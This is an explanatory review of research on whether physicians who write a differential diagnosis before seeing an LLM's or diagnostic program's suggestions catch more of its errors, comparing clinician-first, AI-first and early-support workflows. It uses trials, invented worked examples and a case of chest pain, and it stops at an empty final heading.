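# Writing a diagnosis before consulting a language model: does it protect physicians from the model's errors?

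## How a suggested diagnosis can help or mislead

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on text that produces written answers. Given a physician's description of a patient, an LLM can list conditions that might explain the findings, with reasons for each. Some of the listed diagnoses are wrong, and a physician who follows one can miss the disease the patient has. A physician who dismisses a correct suggestion gets no benefit from the tool. One proposed safeguard is for physicians to write down their own diagnoses before they look at the model's. Whether this helps depends on how physicians arrive at a diagnosis and when they see the suggestion.

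### One patient, several explanations

In an invented case, a woman of 44 sees her general practitioner (GP) about a chest pain that sharpens when she breathes in. She has had it for two days, along with a cough and a slight fever. A chest infection would explain all of this, and is common. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, would also explain it, and is rarer but can be fatal. A strained muscle would explain the pain but not the fever.

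A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. This GP's differential might be chest infection, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), then muscle strain. The GP should exclude the embolism first because it is the most urgent, even though it is not the most likely. Emergency physicians call this doctrine "worst is first". *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2025) recorded it in interviews with eleven emergency physicians about video of their own shifts.

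Physicians think of a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those hypotheses determine what they ask next and how they read the answers, according to earlier research reviewed in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014). Sometimes a diagnosis comes to mind before the patient has reported any symptom, as Melo, Scarpin and colleagues (2011) point out in *How Doctors Generate Diagnostic Hypotheses*. The finding that physicians form hypotheses early dates from the 1970s, when researchers had physicians and students think aloud while they dealt with standardized patients (people trained to play a patient). Students worked in the same way as experts, but the experts had better hypotheses, as *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts.

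Not everyone agrees that this counts as reasoning. In 1985 the evaluator Christine McGuire objected that labels which "pop" into a clinician's head look more like pattern-matching than like hypotheses under test, a criticism that *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* revisits. The distinction hardly matters for the present question, because under either description the clinician has a few candidate diagnoses in mind very early.

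Suppose the GP's first thought is infection. The GP will then ask about phlegm, fever and sick children at home, but may never ask about the calf that has been swollen since a long flight, or may hear about it and dismiss it. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe physicians who skip important checks, or who treat an abnormal finding as normal because it does not fit the diagnosis they have in mind. If the GP now prescribes antibiotics and sends the patient home, that is premature closure, which means stopping the search once a diagnosis seems to fit, without enough information to rule out the others.

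A suggestion could help in this consultation simply by showing the GP the words "pulmonary embolism". Kostopoulou and colleagues designed their nine simulated cases so that a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. In one of them, a pulmonary embolism resembles a chest infection.

### What the software takes in and gives back

Programs that suggest diagnoses are much older than LLMs. Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in the 1980s. The user picks each finding from a controlled vocabulary of more than 6,100 terms, and the program compares the findings with more than 2,680 disease profiles and returns a ranked list. Clicking a diagnosis shows the findings that support it. Isabel, a web-based program that began in paediatrics, takes free text instead and returns ten diagnoses to consider, without ranking them by probability. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006),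 whose affiliations include Isabel's maker, explain in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* that free text was chosen because entering a case into the older programs frequently took more than 15 minutes. Despite the easier entry, junior doctors in a trial cited by Kostopoulou and colleagues sought and examined Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time.

An LLM can take the whole case as input, as written. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with custom instructions, in sessions from December 2024 to January 2025. The physicians pasted in the text of a case. The model returned five diagnoses ranked by likelihood and seven next steps, and could compare its diagnoses with the physician's, with a short critique of each. The physician could then ask it questions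 in ordinary language.

However, the same case text can produce different lists for different physicians, as Everett and colleagues observed in their trial. The model's prose is also just as fluent when it contains a false fact. One physician noticed that the model had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The model's output acknowledged the error only after the physician pointed it out.

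Early LLMs were not clearly more accurate than the older software either. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested DXplain, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult, unpublished cases, asking each for 25 diagnoses per case. With laboratory results included, the right diagnosis was on DXplain's list in 26 cases, on GPT-4's in 23 and on Gemini's in 21. The differences were not statistically significant, the team works in the laboratory that makes DXplain, and newer models have since replaced the two LLMs, which date from early 2024. A more durable result is that DXplain and the LLMs each listed some diagnoses that the other missed, which matters because a suggestion is useful to a physician when it is right and the physician is wrong.

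### Whose answer the clinician gets stuck on

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer seen or formed on later judgment. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. In the case of the woman with chest pain, the GP might consult a model before giving her much thought, and the model might rank chest infection first. If the GP would otherwise have wondered about her calf but now starts from infection and asks questions that suit it, the GP has anchored on the model's answer. If the GP copies the top diagnosis into the notes without comparing it with the findings, that is automation bias. The patient leaves with the same antibiotics in both cases, so scoring only the final diagnoses in a study would not show which error occurred.

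But a clinician can anchor just as well on their own answer. For example, a GP who has already written "chest infection" might read straight past pulmonary embolism in the model's list. Kostopoulou and colleagues call this state a "cognitive set", in which a physician who has represented the problem in one way becomes less open to suggestions that do not match. Ramnarayan and colleagues give a possible example. An expert panel had decided that the work-up for one simulated child must include meningitis or encephalitis as well as an ordinary viral cold. A participant submitted a work-up without meningitis, saw it among Isabel's suggestions, and changed nothing. This is one screen from one participant, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

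Whether clinicians should write a diagnosis before consulting the model is disputed, because doing so may keep them from anchoring on the model's suggestion but may also anchor them more firmly to their own diagnosis.

### Three orders of work

Researchers have tried three main arrangements, some of them directly against each other.

| Step | Clinician-first | AI-first | Early support |
|---|---|---|---|
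| 1 | Clinician studies the case and writes a differential | Clinician gives the model the case | Software draws up a list from the patient's record and the reason for the visit |
| 2 | Clinician gives the model the case | Clinician reads the model's differential | Clinician reads the list of diagnoses to consider |
| 3 | Clinician reads the model's differential | Clinician writes a differential | Clinician questions and examines the patient |
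| 4 | Clinician keeps or revises the first answer | Clinician submits a final answer | Clinician gives a diagnosis |

Trials also call the clinician-first workflow "AI as second opinion" or "Human-First", and the AI-first workflow "AI as first opinion". In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinician-first group had to paste their own answers into the model along with the case. A model given the clinician's answer may drift towards it.

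Some of the emergency physicians whom Manojlovich and colleagues interviewed already wrote down their differential diagnosis, on paper or in the record, because it made the possibilities explicit and helped them avoid missing things. The clinician-first rule makes this habit a requirement. It is therefore a form of cognitive forcing, a step in the procedure that makes a person think before accepting an answer. Deliberate reflection also requires a structured review in which the clinician lists the findings for and against each diagnosis.

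In both early support and the AI-first workflow, clinicians see the computer's suggestions before committing to a diagnosis, but they see them at different moments. Kostopoulou and colleagues used DXplain to generate lists of possible diagnoses from little more than the patient's age, sex, risk factors, medication, past illnesses and presenting complaint. Each list held 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, so it didn't favour any of them. It stayed on the GP's screen for at least 20 seconds and then disappeared, though the GP could bring it back with a button. The GP could start asking questions only after this, so the list could influence what they asked.

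Most AI-first trials cannot show whether a model's suggestions change which findings a clinician looks for, because they are vignette studies, in which clinicians diagnose written or simulated cases instead of patients. A written case usually includes the history, examination and test results, so a swollen calf is on the page whether or not the reader would have asked about it. The model's list of diagnoses can still change how the clinician weighs those findings. Newer designs provide the advice during the conversation with the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, describes voice-integrated help for physicians who interview a simulated patient.

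### Helpful and harmful switches

A physician who sees a model's diagnosis can make a helpful switch, giving up a wrong diagnosis for the model's right one, or a harmful switch, giving up a right diagnosis for the model's wrong one. Physicians can also keep a right diagnosis despite bad advice, or a wrong one despite good advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls harmful switches "over-reliance", and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls right answers that turned wrong after contact with the model "AI-induced errors".

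Researchers can count how often advice changes a clinician's diagnosis only if they know the clinician's first answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the researcher knows what the person would have predicted before seeing the advice. In an AI-first workflow nobody records that answer, so researchers have to infer the effect of the advice by comparing groups. Agreement between clinician and software is a poor measure of that effect. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which the clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's differential 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see that differential, and the figure does not separate those it persuaded from those who would have made the same diagnosis anyway.

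When physicians record an answer before seeing the model's, researchers can count how often they then change it for better or worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing the answer of a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Of 736 answers, 521 were right at first and 608 were right the second time. The model was right in 171 of the 215 cases that the physicians first got wrong, and they switched to its answer in 110 of those 171 (64%). It was wrong in 48 of the cases that they first got right, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of those (35%). The physicians gave up 23 right answers in total, but the model seems to have been right in the other six cases, so bad advice does not explain them.

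The total therefore depends on how many chances the model creates for each kind of switch, and on what share of those chances the clinician takes. An invented example shows how the two interact. Of 100 cases, a clinician working alone gets 70 right. Model A is right in 20 of the 30 misses and wrong in 5 of the 70 successes. Model B is right in only 10 of the misses and wrong in 20 of the successes. Suppose that in the AI-first workflow clinicians make 70% of the possible helpful switches and 40% of the possible harmful ones, and that writing first makes them more stubborn in both directions, so that the shares fall to 60% and 20%. (Strictly, an AI-first clinician has no written answer to abandon, so a switch there is a departure from what they would have said alone.)

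| Invented example, 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone | 85 | 60 |
| AI-first | 70 + 14 − 2 = 82 | 70 + 7 − 8 = 69 |
| Clinician-first | 70 + 12 − 1 = 81 | 70 + 6 − 4 = 72 |

"AI alone" means the model's own answers, scored without a clinician's changes. With model A, the AI-first workflow gets one more case right than writing a diagnosis first. With model B, it gets three fewer right, and the clinician does slightly worse than with no model. The clinicians' habits are the same in both columns, so the better order depends on the model's accuracy as well as the clinician's resistance to bad advice.

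Let *H* be the number of possible helpful switches and *M* the number of possible harmful ones. Moving from clinician-first to AI-first gains 0.1 × *H* correct diagnoses and loses 0.2 × *M*, so with these shares AI-first gives more correct diagnoses whenever *H* is more than twice *M*. That holds for model A (*H* = 20, *M* = 5) but not for model B (*H* = 10, *M* = 20). In the study by Chanda and colleagues, *H* was 171 and *M* was 48, which would favor AI-first. However, the factor of two comes from invented shares, and real clinicians may behave quite differently.

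Models with the same overall accuracy can differ in this ratio. Consider two more hypothetical models, each right in 75 of the 100 cases. The first is right in 8 cases that the clinician misses and wrong in 3 that the clinician gets right, and the AI-first workflow is very slightly better with it. For the second model, those numbers are 20 and 15. It can correct the clinician more often but also mislead the clinician more often, and the clinician-first workflow is better with it, by 79 to 78.

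The sums also weight all errors equally, although some are more serious than others. Under model A, the AI-first workflow produces two more helpful switches and one more harmful one. If the harmful switch is a missed embolism and the helpful ones are muscle strains that would have healed anyway, the workflow with the lower total is better.

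## The case for writing the differential first

Supporters of the clinician-first workflow argue that physicians catch more of a model's errors when they think the case through before seeing its answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university department's account of a 2026 dermatology study, makes this argument, and Xu and colleagues, who ran the study, recommend a Human-First workflow. There are several reasons to expect it to work. A diagnosis that the clinician writes alone is a separate opinion, and it makes any disagreement with the model visible. Writing it takes effort that the clinician could skip if the model answered first. It also keeps the clinician in practice and leaves a record of which ideas came from the clinician and which from the model. These claims lead to different predictions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

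### A separate opinion

Suppose a clinician is right in 70 of 100 cases and a model in 80, and that their errors are independent. Both are then right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) and both wrong in 6 (0.3 × 0.2 × 100). In the other 38, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, their diagnosis is right at least 90% of the time (56 of 62), more often than either is alone. The cases where they differ need another test or a colleague's opinion. If the clinician instead reads the model's answer first and always copies it, the two agree in all 100 cases, and their shared answer is right only 80% of the time.

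Real errors overlap more than this, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the model was wrong on 20% of the answers the physicians first got wrong, but on only 9% of those they first got right. Still, the physicians' first answers were right in 48 of the model's 92 errors, so they could have corrected about half. Writing first can prevent only the extra overlap that comes from reading the model's answer, not the overlap that comes from hard cases.

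If that extra overlap is real, clinicians who see the advice at once should agree more often with it, whether it is right or wrong, and with each other. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The advice came from an image classifier, not an LLM. It gave a confidence for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers. A finding counted as truly present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 expert radiologists had marked it.

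| Result in the X-ray study | Output shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the tool | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that readers marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the tool was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the tool was wrong | 62% | 66% |
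| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

("Clear-cut" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.)

The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% line. The classifier's confidence is nearly the same for a finding at 59% and one at 61%, but only the second gets a red triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that crossing the line raised the chance that a reader marked the finding by 24 percentage points when readers saw the output from the start, and by 11 points when they answered first. Readers who saw the output from the start also agreed more with each other. They scored 0.55 on a standard measure of agreement, compared with 0.49 for the answer-first group, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

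These results support the claim that writing first keeps opinions separate. They don't show that separate opinions produced better diagnoses, since the answer-first readers did slightly better when the tool was wrong and slightly worse when it was right, and the study was too small to establish accuracy differences of this size. Two earlier experiments with laypeople, which Fogliato and colleagues cite, also gave mixed results. One, by Green and Chen, found marginal gains when people had to make a prediction before seeing the computer's, and the other found no difference.

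### Disagreement that the clinician can see

A GP who has written "chest infection" and then reads "pulmonary embolism" at the top of the model's list knows that there is a conflict to resolve. A GP who read the model's list first may never notice that they would have said something else. Everett and colleagues built their system around this idea: GPT-4 set out its comparison in a table that marked each diagnosis as the physician's, the model's or both. (In about 10% of the clinician-first cases the model failed to display the table.)

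The X-ray study suggests that answering first may make clinicians look less hard at cases where they and the model differ, although visible disagreement is supposed to have the opposite effect. Readers could indicate any finding on which they would want a colleague's opinion. For findings that they had marked but the tool had not flagged, readers who saw the output from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for answer-first readers. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The estimates are rough, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But answer-first readers also often spent very little time on the tool's output after revealing it.

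In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the 43 clinician-first physicians (33%) also put no further questions to the model after submitting the case, compared with 3 of the 27 in the AI-first group (11%). All 14 still changed something in their answers, so a physician can take account of a disagreement without discussing it. The table may have made questions unnecessary for some of them. Neither study supports the idea that clinicians will investigate a conflict simply because they wrote their answer first.

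### The effort that a ready answer removes

Medicine used cognitive forcing, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative, before anyone applied it to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice because they doubted that people make the effort to check each suggestion. They hypothesized that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow or ignore its suggestions on that basis. If so, explaining a suggestion does little good unless something makes the person read the explanation critically.

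They tested the idea on 199 American adults recruited online and not chosen for medical knowledge. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrate.

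Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. Others worked with one of three forcing designs. In the "update" design, they chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds, the same order as in the clinician-first workflow. In the second design, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

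| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Over all meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy. Since only a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that people in the forcing designs did somewhat worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% correct instead of 72%, as calculated from rounded averages. This is the same trade-off between helpful and harmful switches as in the invented models A and B.

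There are two further reasons not to read these numbers as the effect of writing first. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences among them, so answering first may have worked no better than a 30-second wait. The benefit also varied with "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. High scorers followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions without forcing and 57% with it. Low scorers followed 50% without forcing and 37% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians may mostly be high scorers, but this study doesn't show whether they are. Participants also tended to handle the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

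In the X-ray study, the answer-first group marked almost the same share of flagged critical findings as the other group. Nearly all of the difference came from non-critical findings. Fogliato and colleagues think the radiologists may already have been working harder on the critical ones. If so, requiring a first answer helps most in routine cases, where physicians pay less attention. For the woman with chest pain, it would help a busy GP who thinks she has an ordinary infection more than a GP who is already worried about a clot.

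More effort also will not help physicians list a disease they have never heard of, whatever the workflow. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do.

### A record of who thought what

Written first answers let researchers count switches and can also serve as a baseline. Everett and colleagues used the first answers from their clinician-first group to measure how physicians perform without AI, so they didn't need a separate control group. A hospital could use such records to find out whether its clinicians ignore good advice or accept bad advice. The records should reveal harms that a comparison of averages would hide.

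Studies of older diagnostic software support this. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) recruited 216 people at three American academic medical centers, with equal numbers of internal medicine faculty, senior residents and fourth-year students. Each participant worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases drawn from real patients, wrote a ranked list of diagnoses, consulted either ILIAD (which covered 920 diseases) or Quick Medical Reference (623), and wrote a second list.

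The right diagnosis was on the first list in 39.5% of cases and on the second in 45.4%, a net gain of about six percentage points. In 232 cases (12.0%) it appeared only after the consultation, and in 117 cases (6.0%) it was on the first list but not the second. Participants therefore dropped the right diagnosis in about 15% of the 764 cases in which they had initially listed it. Writing it down did not guarantee that they kept it, although the counts do not show whether they dropped it for something the program had suggested. Students gained more than residents and faculty did.

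Ramnarayan and colleagues used the same before-and-after design for Isabel, with 76 British paediatricians and medical students and 24 simulated cases. They protected the first answer more carefully than most researchers do, by preventing participants from changing it once they had seen Isabel's suggestions. Participants also could not reread the case, which reduced the chance that any improvement came from a second look. After seeing the suggestions, participants added at least one diagnosis that the expert panel considered important in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%). All these additions were on Isabel's list, which suggests that the software prompted them.

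No participant deleted an important diagnosis after consulting Isabel, whereas the right diagnosis disappeared in 6% of cases in the study by Friedman and colleagues. One likely reason is that participants could add a diagnosis without removing one. Their lists grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7 on average, and the number of irrelevant diagnoses doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. Participants did drop important tests from their plans in 44 episodes. Those who finished all 12 assigned cases had missed at least one important diagnosis in 5.5 of them before the advice, and still did in 5.0 afterwards.

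Both studies show that people can still benefit from software after committing to a differential. Neither had a group that saw the software's suggestions first, so they offer no evidence that writing the differential first is better. Recording the first differential was still useful, because the final lists alone could not have revealed the 117 lost diagnoses.

### Staying in practice

*Ontological deskilling* (2026) reviews accounts of physician deskilling in which clinicians who delegate a task to software lose the repetition and correction that would have maintained their skill. A clinician who writes a differential for every patient keeps practicing diagnosis. If this argument is right, then after a year of using the model, such clinicians should still diagnose as well without it as they did before, while those who always read its answer first should get worse.

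The best direct evidence that AI can erode a clinical skill comes from colonoscopy, where software points out possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using the software routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from thinking of diseases that might explain a cough.

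No trial appears to have tested whether forming a diagnosis before consulting the model remedies lost skill. Sánchez describes "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system and then verifies any disagreement, but this is a conceptual framework, and nobody has estimated its effects. A proper test would assign each clinician to one order of work for months and then examine them without the model, whereas the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked for one hour. The remedy could also fail because clinicians who know they can immediately see the model's list may write a single hasty diagnosis to satisfy the rule, which would give them little practice.

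### The clinician's own answer as an anchor

The main objection to writing first is that physicians then anchor on their own answer instead of the model's. The strongest evidence for this is again the X-ray study. The answer-first radiologists evaluated 10,560 findings and changed their minds on only 70, which is 5% of the findings where their provisional answer differed from the tool's. The tool was more accurate overall than they were (94% against 90%), so they seem to have passed up useful corrections. They also considered its advice useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, although with so few readers this difference could be due to chance.

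Fogliato and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why people resist revising their conclusions. People dislike abandoning work they have already done, they look for evidence that they were right, and reopening a finished analysis takes effort. They also cite research finding that people regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

But the radiologists' stubbornness was more reasonable than it appears from the 5% alone. Only 52% of the tool's flags were correct by the panel's standard, so a reader who refused to add a flagged finding was often right. The tool also showed only a number and a triangle for each of 33 findings per image, without giving reasons. This differs from a physician reading an LLM's argument for one overlooked diagnosis.

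Writing an answer first evidently does not stop physicians from accepting a model's help. The physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues had all answered first, and they still switched in most of the cases where switching would have helped. Everett and colleagues required their clinician-first group to revise or confirm each answer after reading the model's. On a four-point scale covering the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians' scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eight scores rose by all four points, and none fell by more than two.

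Supporters can add that a GP who consults the model without writing anything down already has a first hypothesis and may be just as attached to it. This is plausible, but committing a diagnosis to paper could strengthen the attachment, and the revisions above don't rule that out. They show that physicians who wrote first changed their minds fairly often, but not whether they would have accepted the same suggestion more readily if it had come earlier. In the trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, GPs did not clearly benefit from suggestions that arrived only after they had worked through the case.

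## The case for showing suggestions before the clinician settles on a diagnosis

Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that diagnostic software has achieved little in four decades partly because its advice comes too late. Usually the physician collects information about the patient, types it into the program, and only then gets suggestions. They propose early support instead, with a list of possible diagnoses on the screen before the GP asks any questions.

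### How late advice can fail

Suppose the GP in the invented case has settled on an infection without asking about the woman's calf, and now consults a program. Without the swelling in its input, the program may rank embolism low or leave it out. Even if embolism appears, the GP may already be too attached to the first diagnosis to take it seriously. The GP also had to decide to consult the program, and physicians do not necessarily know when they need advice.

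An early hypothesis can distort later thinking through what psychologists call "predecisional information distortion", in which people interpret new evidence in favor of a judgment they are still forming. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, noted that researchers had found this in physicians but had not investigated whether it leads to misdiagnosis.

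*The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers* (Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence. GPs thought aloud after reading a short description of a patient who might have cancer. Those who did not mention cancer then were less likely to diagnose it at the end of the consultation or to refer the patient to a specialist. The number of cancer-related questions they asked explained 29% of this association, so most of it must have some other explanation. For example, GPs who know more about cancer may think of it sooner and recognize it more easily, in which case showing a list to the other GPs would help less than the association suggests.

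### The trial with 297 GPs

Kostopoulou and colleagues tested whether the timing of suggestions matters by randomly assigning 297 GPs in England, 30 of them trainees, to three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients on a website while on the phone to a researcher. When the GP asked a question, the researcher picked the answer from a prepared set and displayed it on the GP's screen. Three patients had chest pain, three had abdominal pain and three were short of breath. In one case, the right diagnosis was ovarian cancer and the more common alternative was irritable bowel syndrome.

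The control group worked without suggestions. The early-support group saw a list of suggested diagnoses before asking any questions. GPs in the late-support group saw a list only after they had finished their questions and entered a diagnosis and a management plan. They could then ask more questions and change their answers. Their list left out diagnoses they had already done enough to rule out. For example, if a GP had checked whether the chest wall was tender, costochondritis (inflamed rib cartilage) no longer appeared.

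| Group | Right diagnoses (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio against control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 63% (60 to 67) | – |
| Early support | 69% (66 to 73) | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late support | 65% (62 to 70) | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The odds are the number of right diagnoses for each wrong one. They were about 1.70 in the control group (63 ÷ 37) and 2.23 with early support (69 ÷ 31). Dividing the second by the first gives the odds ratio of 1.31. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval for late support includes 1, so the trial did not establish any benefit from late support.

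The number needed to treat with early support was 17, meaning that GPs would have to see about 17 similar patients with the list for one more to be diagnosed correctly. They would misdiagnose about 6.3 of the 17 without the list and about 5.3 with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 146, so the true benefit could be considerable or almost nothing. The number needed to treat also depends on how often GPs are wrong without the list. If they misdiagnosed only 5% of their patients and the odds ratio stayed the same, the number would be about 90.

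A second analysis, which adjusted for case difficulty and GP experience, produced an odds ratio of 1.91 and a number needed to treat of 7. These figures are harder to interpret because the analysis also allowed the effect of the list to vary with difficulty and experience. In such a model, the main odds ratio normally describes one baseline group rather than all the cases, so the figure of 17 is safer to use.

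The researchers compared each kind of support with the control group, but did not compare early support with late support. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, but that does not show that early and late support differ in effect. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives an odds ratio of about 1.2 for early against late support, with a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 1.5, so early lists may well be better than late ones, but this trial does not establish that they are.

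The trial also did not measure how well GPs resist bad advice. Each list held between 9 and 22 diagnoses and always included the right one, so no GP had to notice that it was missing. Most of the others were wrong, and the accuracy figures include any cases in which a GP wrongly chose one of them. But no list presented a wrong diagnosis as the likely answer, as an LLM sometimes does.

It is also unclear whether early lists worked by changing the GPs' questions. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in the number of questions or the time taken, which is encouraging for busy clinics. GPs who saw early lists could still have asked about different things, but the published analysis did not compare the content of the questions.

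### Testing the list with actors as patients

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, built the early list into a commercial patient-record system. When the GP entered chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness as the reason for the visit, the system showed 16 to 22 diagnoses, grouped into common, uncommon and rare. The GP could click a diagnosis to see its symptoms and signs and mark them as present or absent. The program then reordered the diagnoses within each group by how many matching findings the GP had entered.

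Thirty-four London GPs used the prototype in a mock consulting room, with actors playing the patients. Each GP saw six patients using the usual record system and, on a later day, six others using the prototype. They made the right diagnosis in 101 of 204 consultations without the prototype (49.5%) and 119 of 204 with it (58.3%), an odds ratio of 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). Consultations averaged 14.4 minutes and 2.8 tests with the prototype, and 13.7 minutes and 2.5 tests without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the actors were equally satisfied in both sessions.

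This study is closer to real practice than one run on a website, but it is a weaker test of timing because no GP saw the list late. The tool also offered more than a list, since a GP who clicked "pulmonary embolism" could see which symptoms to ask about. The GPs always used the prototype in their second session, after they had practiced on six actors.

The researchers tested for a practice effect by checking whether GPs improved from the first patient to the sixth within each session. They found no significant improvement and concluded that the tool alone produced the gain. However, the estimated odds ratios were 1.10 in the first session and 1.13 in the second. If these are changes per patient, as the method implies, even 1.10 would multiply the odds by about 1.8 over six patients, which is more than the tool's whole apparent effect. The estimates are also compatible with no improvement,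 but practice could explain some or all of the gain. The randomized trial is better evidence that early lists help.

Kostopoulou and colleagues did not know how the tool affected GPs' thinking, but they suggested that it might interrupt a quick intuitive judgment and make the GP more cautious. They also suggested other ways to do this, including asking GPs to generate their own differential first. The leading advocates of early lists therefore object to advice that comes after the GP has finished investigating, not to writing a differential first.

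### Whether a list makes physicians doubt themselves

The same research group later ran three online experiments with family physicians in England to find out how early suggestions work. The physicians read a short description of a patient, wrote down a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In the first two experiments, each physician assessed two patients and then saw a list of suggestions for only one of them. In the third, each physician assessed a single patient, always with a list. All could get more information before giving a final diagnosis. If the list works by creating doubt, physicians who see it should become less certain, look for more information, interpret it more evenly and change their minds more often.

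In the first experiment, with 194 physicians, certainty fell by 0.99 points with a list and 0.72 without. Physicians changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with a list and 47% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven more facts about each patient, such as family history, and rate how well each one supported their first diagnosis. The researchers had written these facts to be uninformative, but physicians rated them as more supportive when they had seen a list than when they had not, by 0.37 points on a 10-point scale. This difference was in the wrong direction, and the researchers suspected that many physicians had found their own diagnosis on the list and felt reassured.

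To test this, they ran a third experiment with new physicians and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. These physicians changed their first diagnosis more often than those whose list had included it (odds ratio 2.1), but not significantly more often than physicians who had no list in the second experiment. So a list can apparently confirm a first impression as well as challenge it. A GP who expects the woman with chest pain to have an infection will probably find "chest infection" on any sensible list, a few lines away from "pulmonary embolism".

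These experiments do not invalidate the trial with 297 GPs. They were short, with one or two cases per physician and much less information to explore. The researchers also note that having to state a diagnosis and rate their certainty at the start may have made physicians reluctant to change their minds. That reluctance would be a problem for the clinician-first workflow too, although the researchers did not test this explanation by leaving out the first answer.

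The physicians' certainty had a more consistent effect than the list. In the second experiment, each extra point of initial certainty reduced the odds of a changed diagnosis by about a third. More certain physicians also requested fewer facts and saw more support for their diagnosis in those facts.

The earlier prototype may have broadened what GPs looked for. The group analyzed the notes from the consultations with actors and found that unaided GPs had mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, while GPs with the tool had also recorded observations related to other possibilities. But the tool displayed the symptoms of each diagnosis for the GP to mark, which may partly explain the fuller notes.

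### A trial that favored late suggestions

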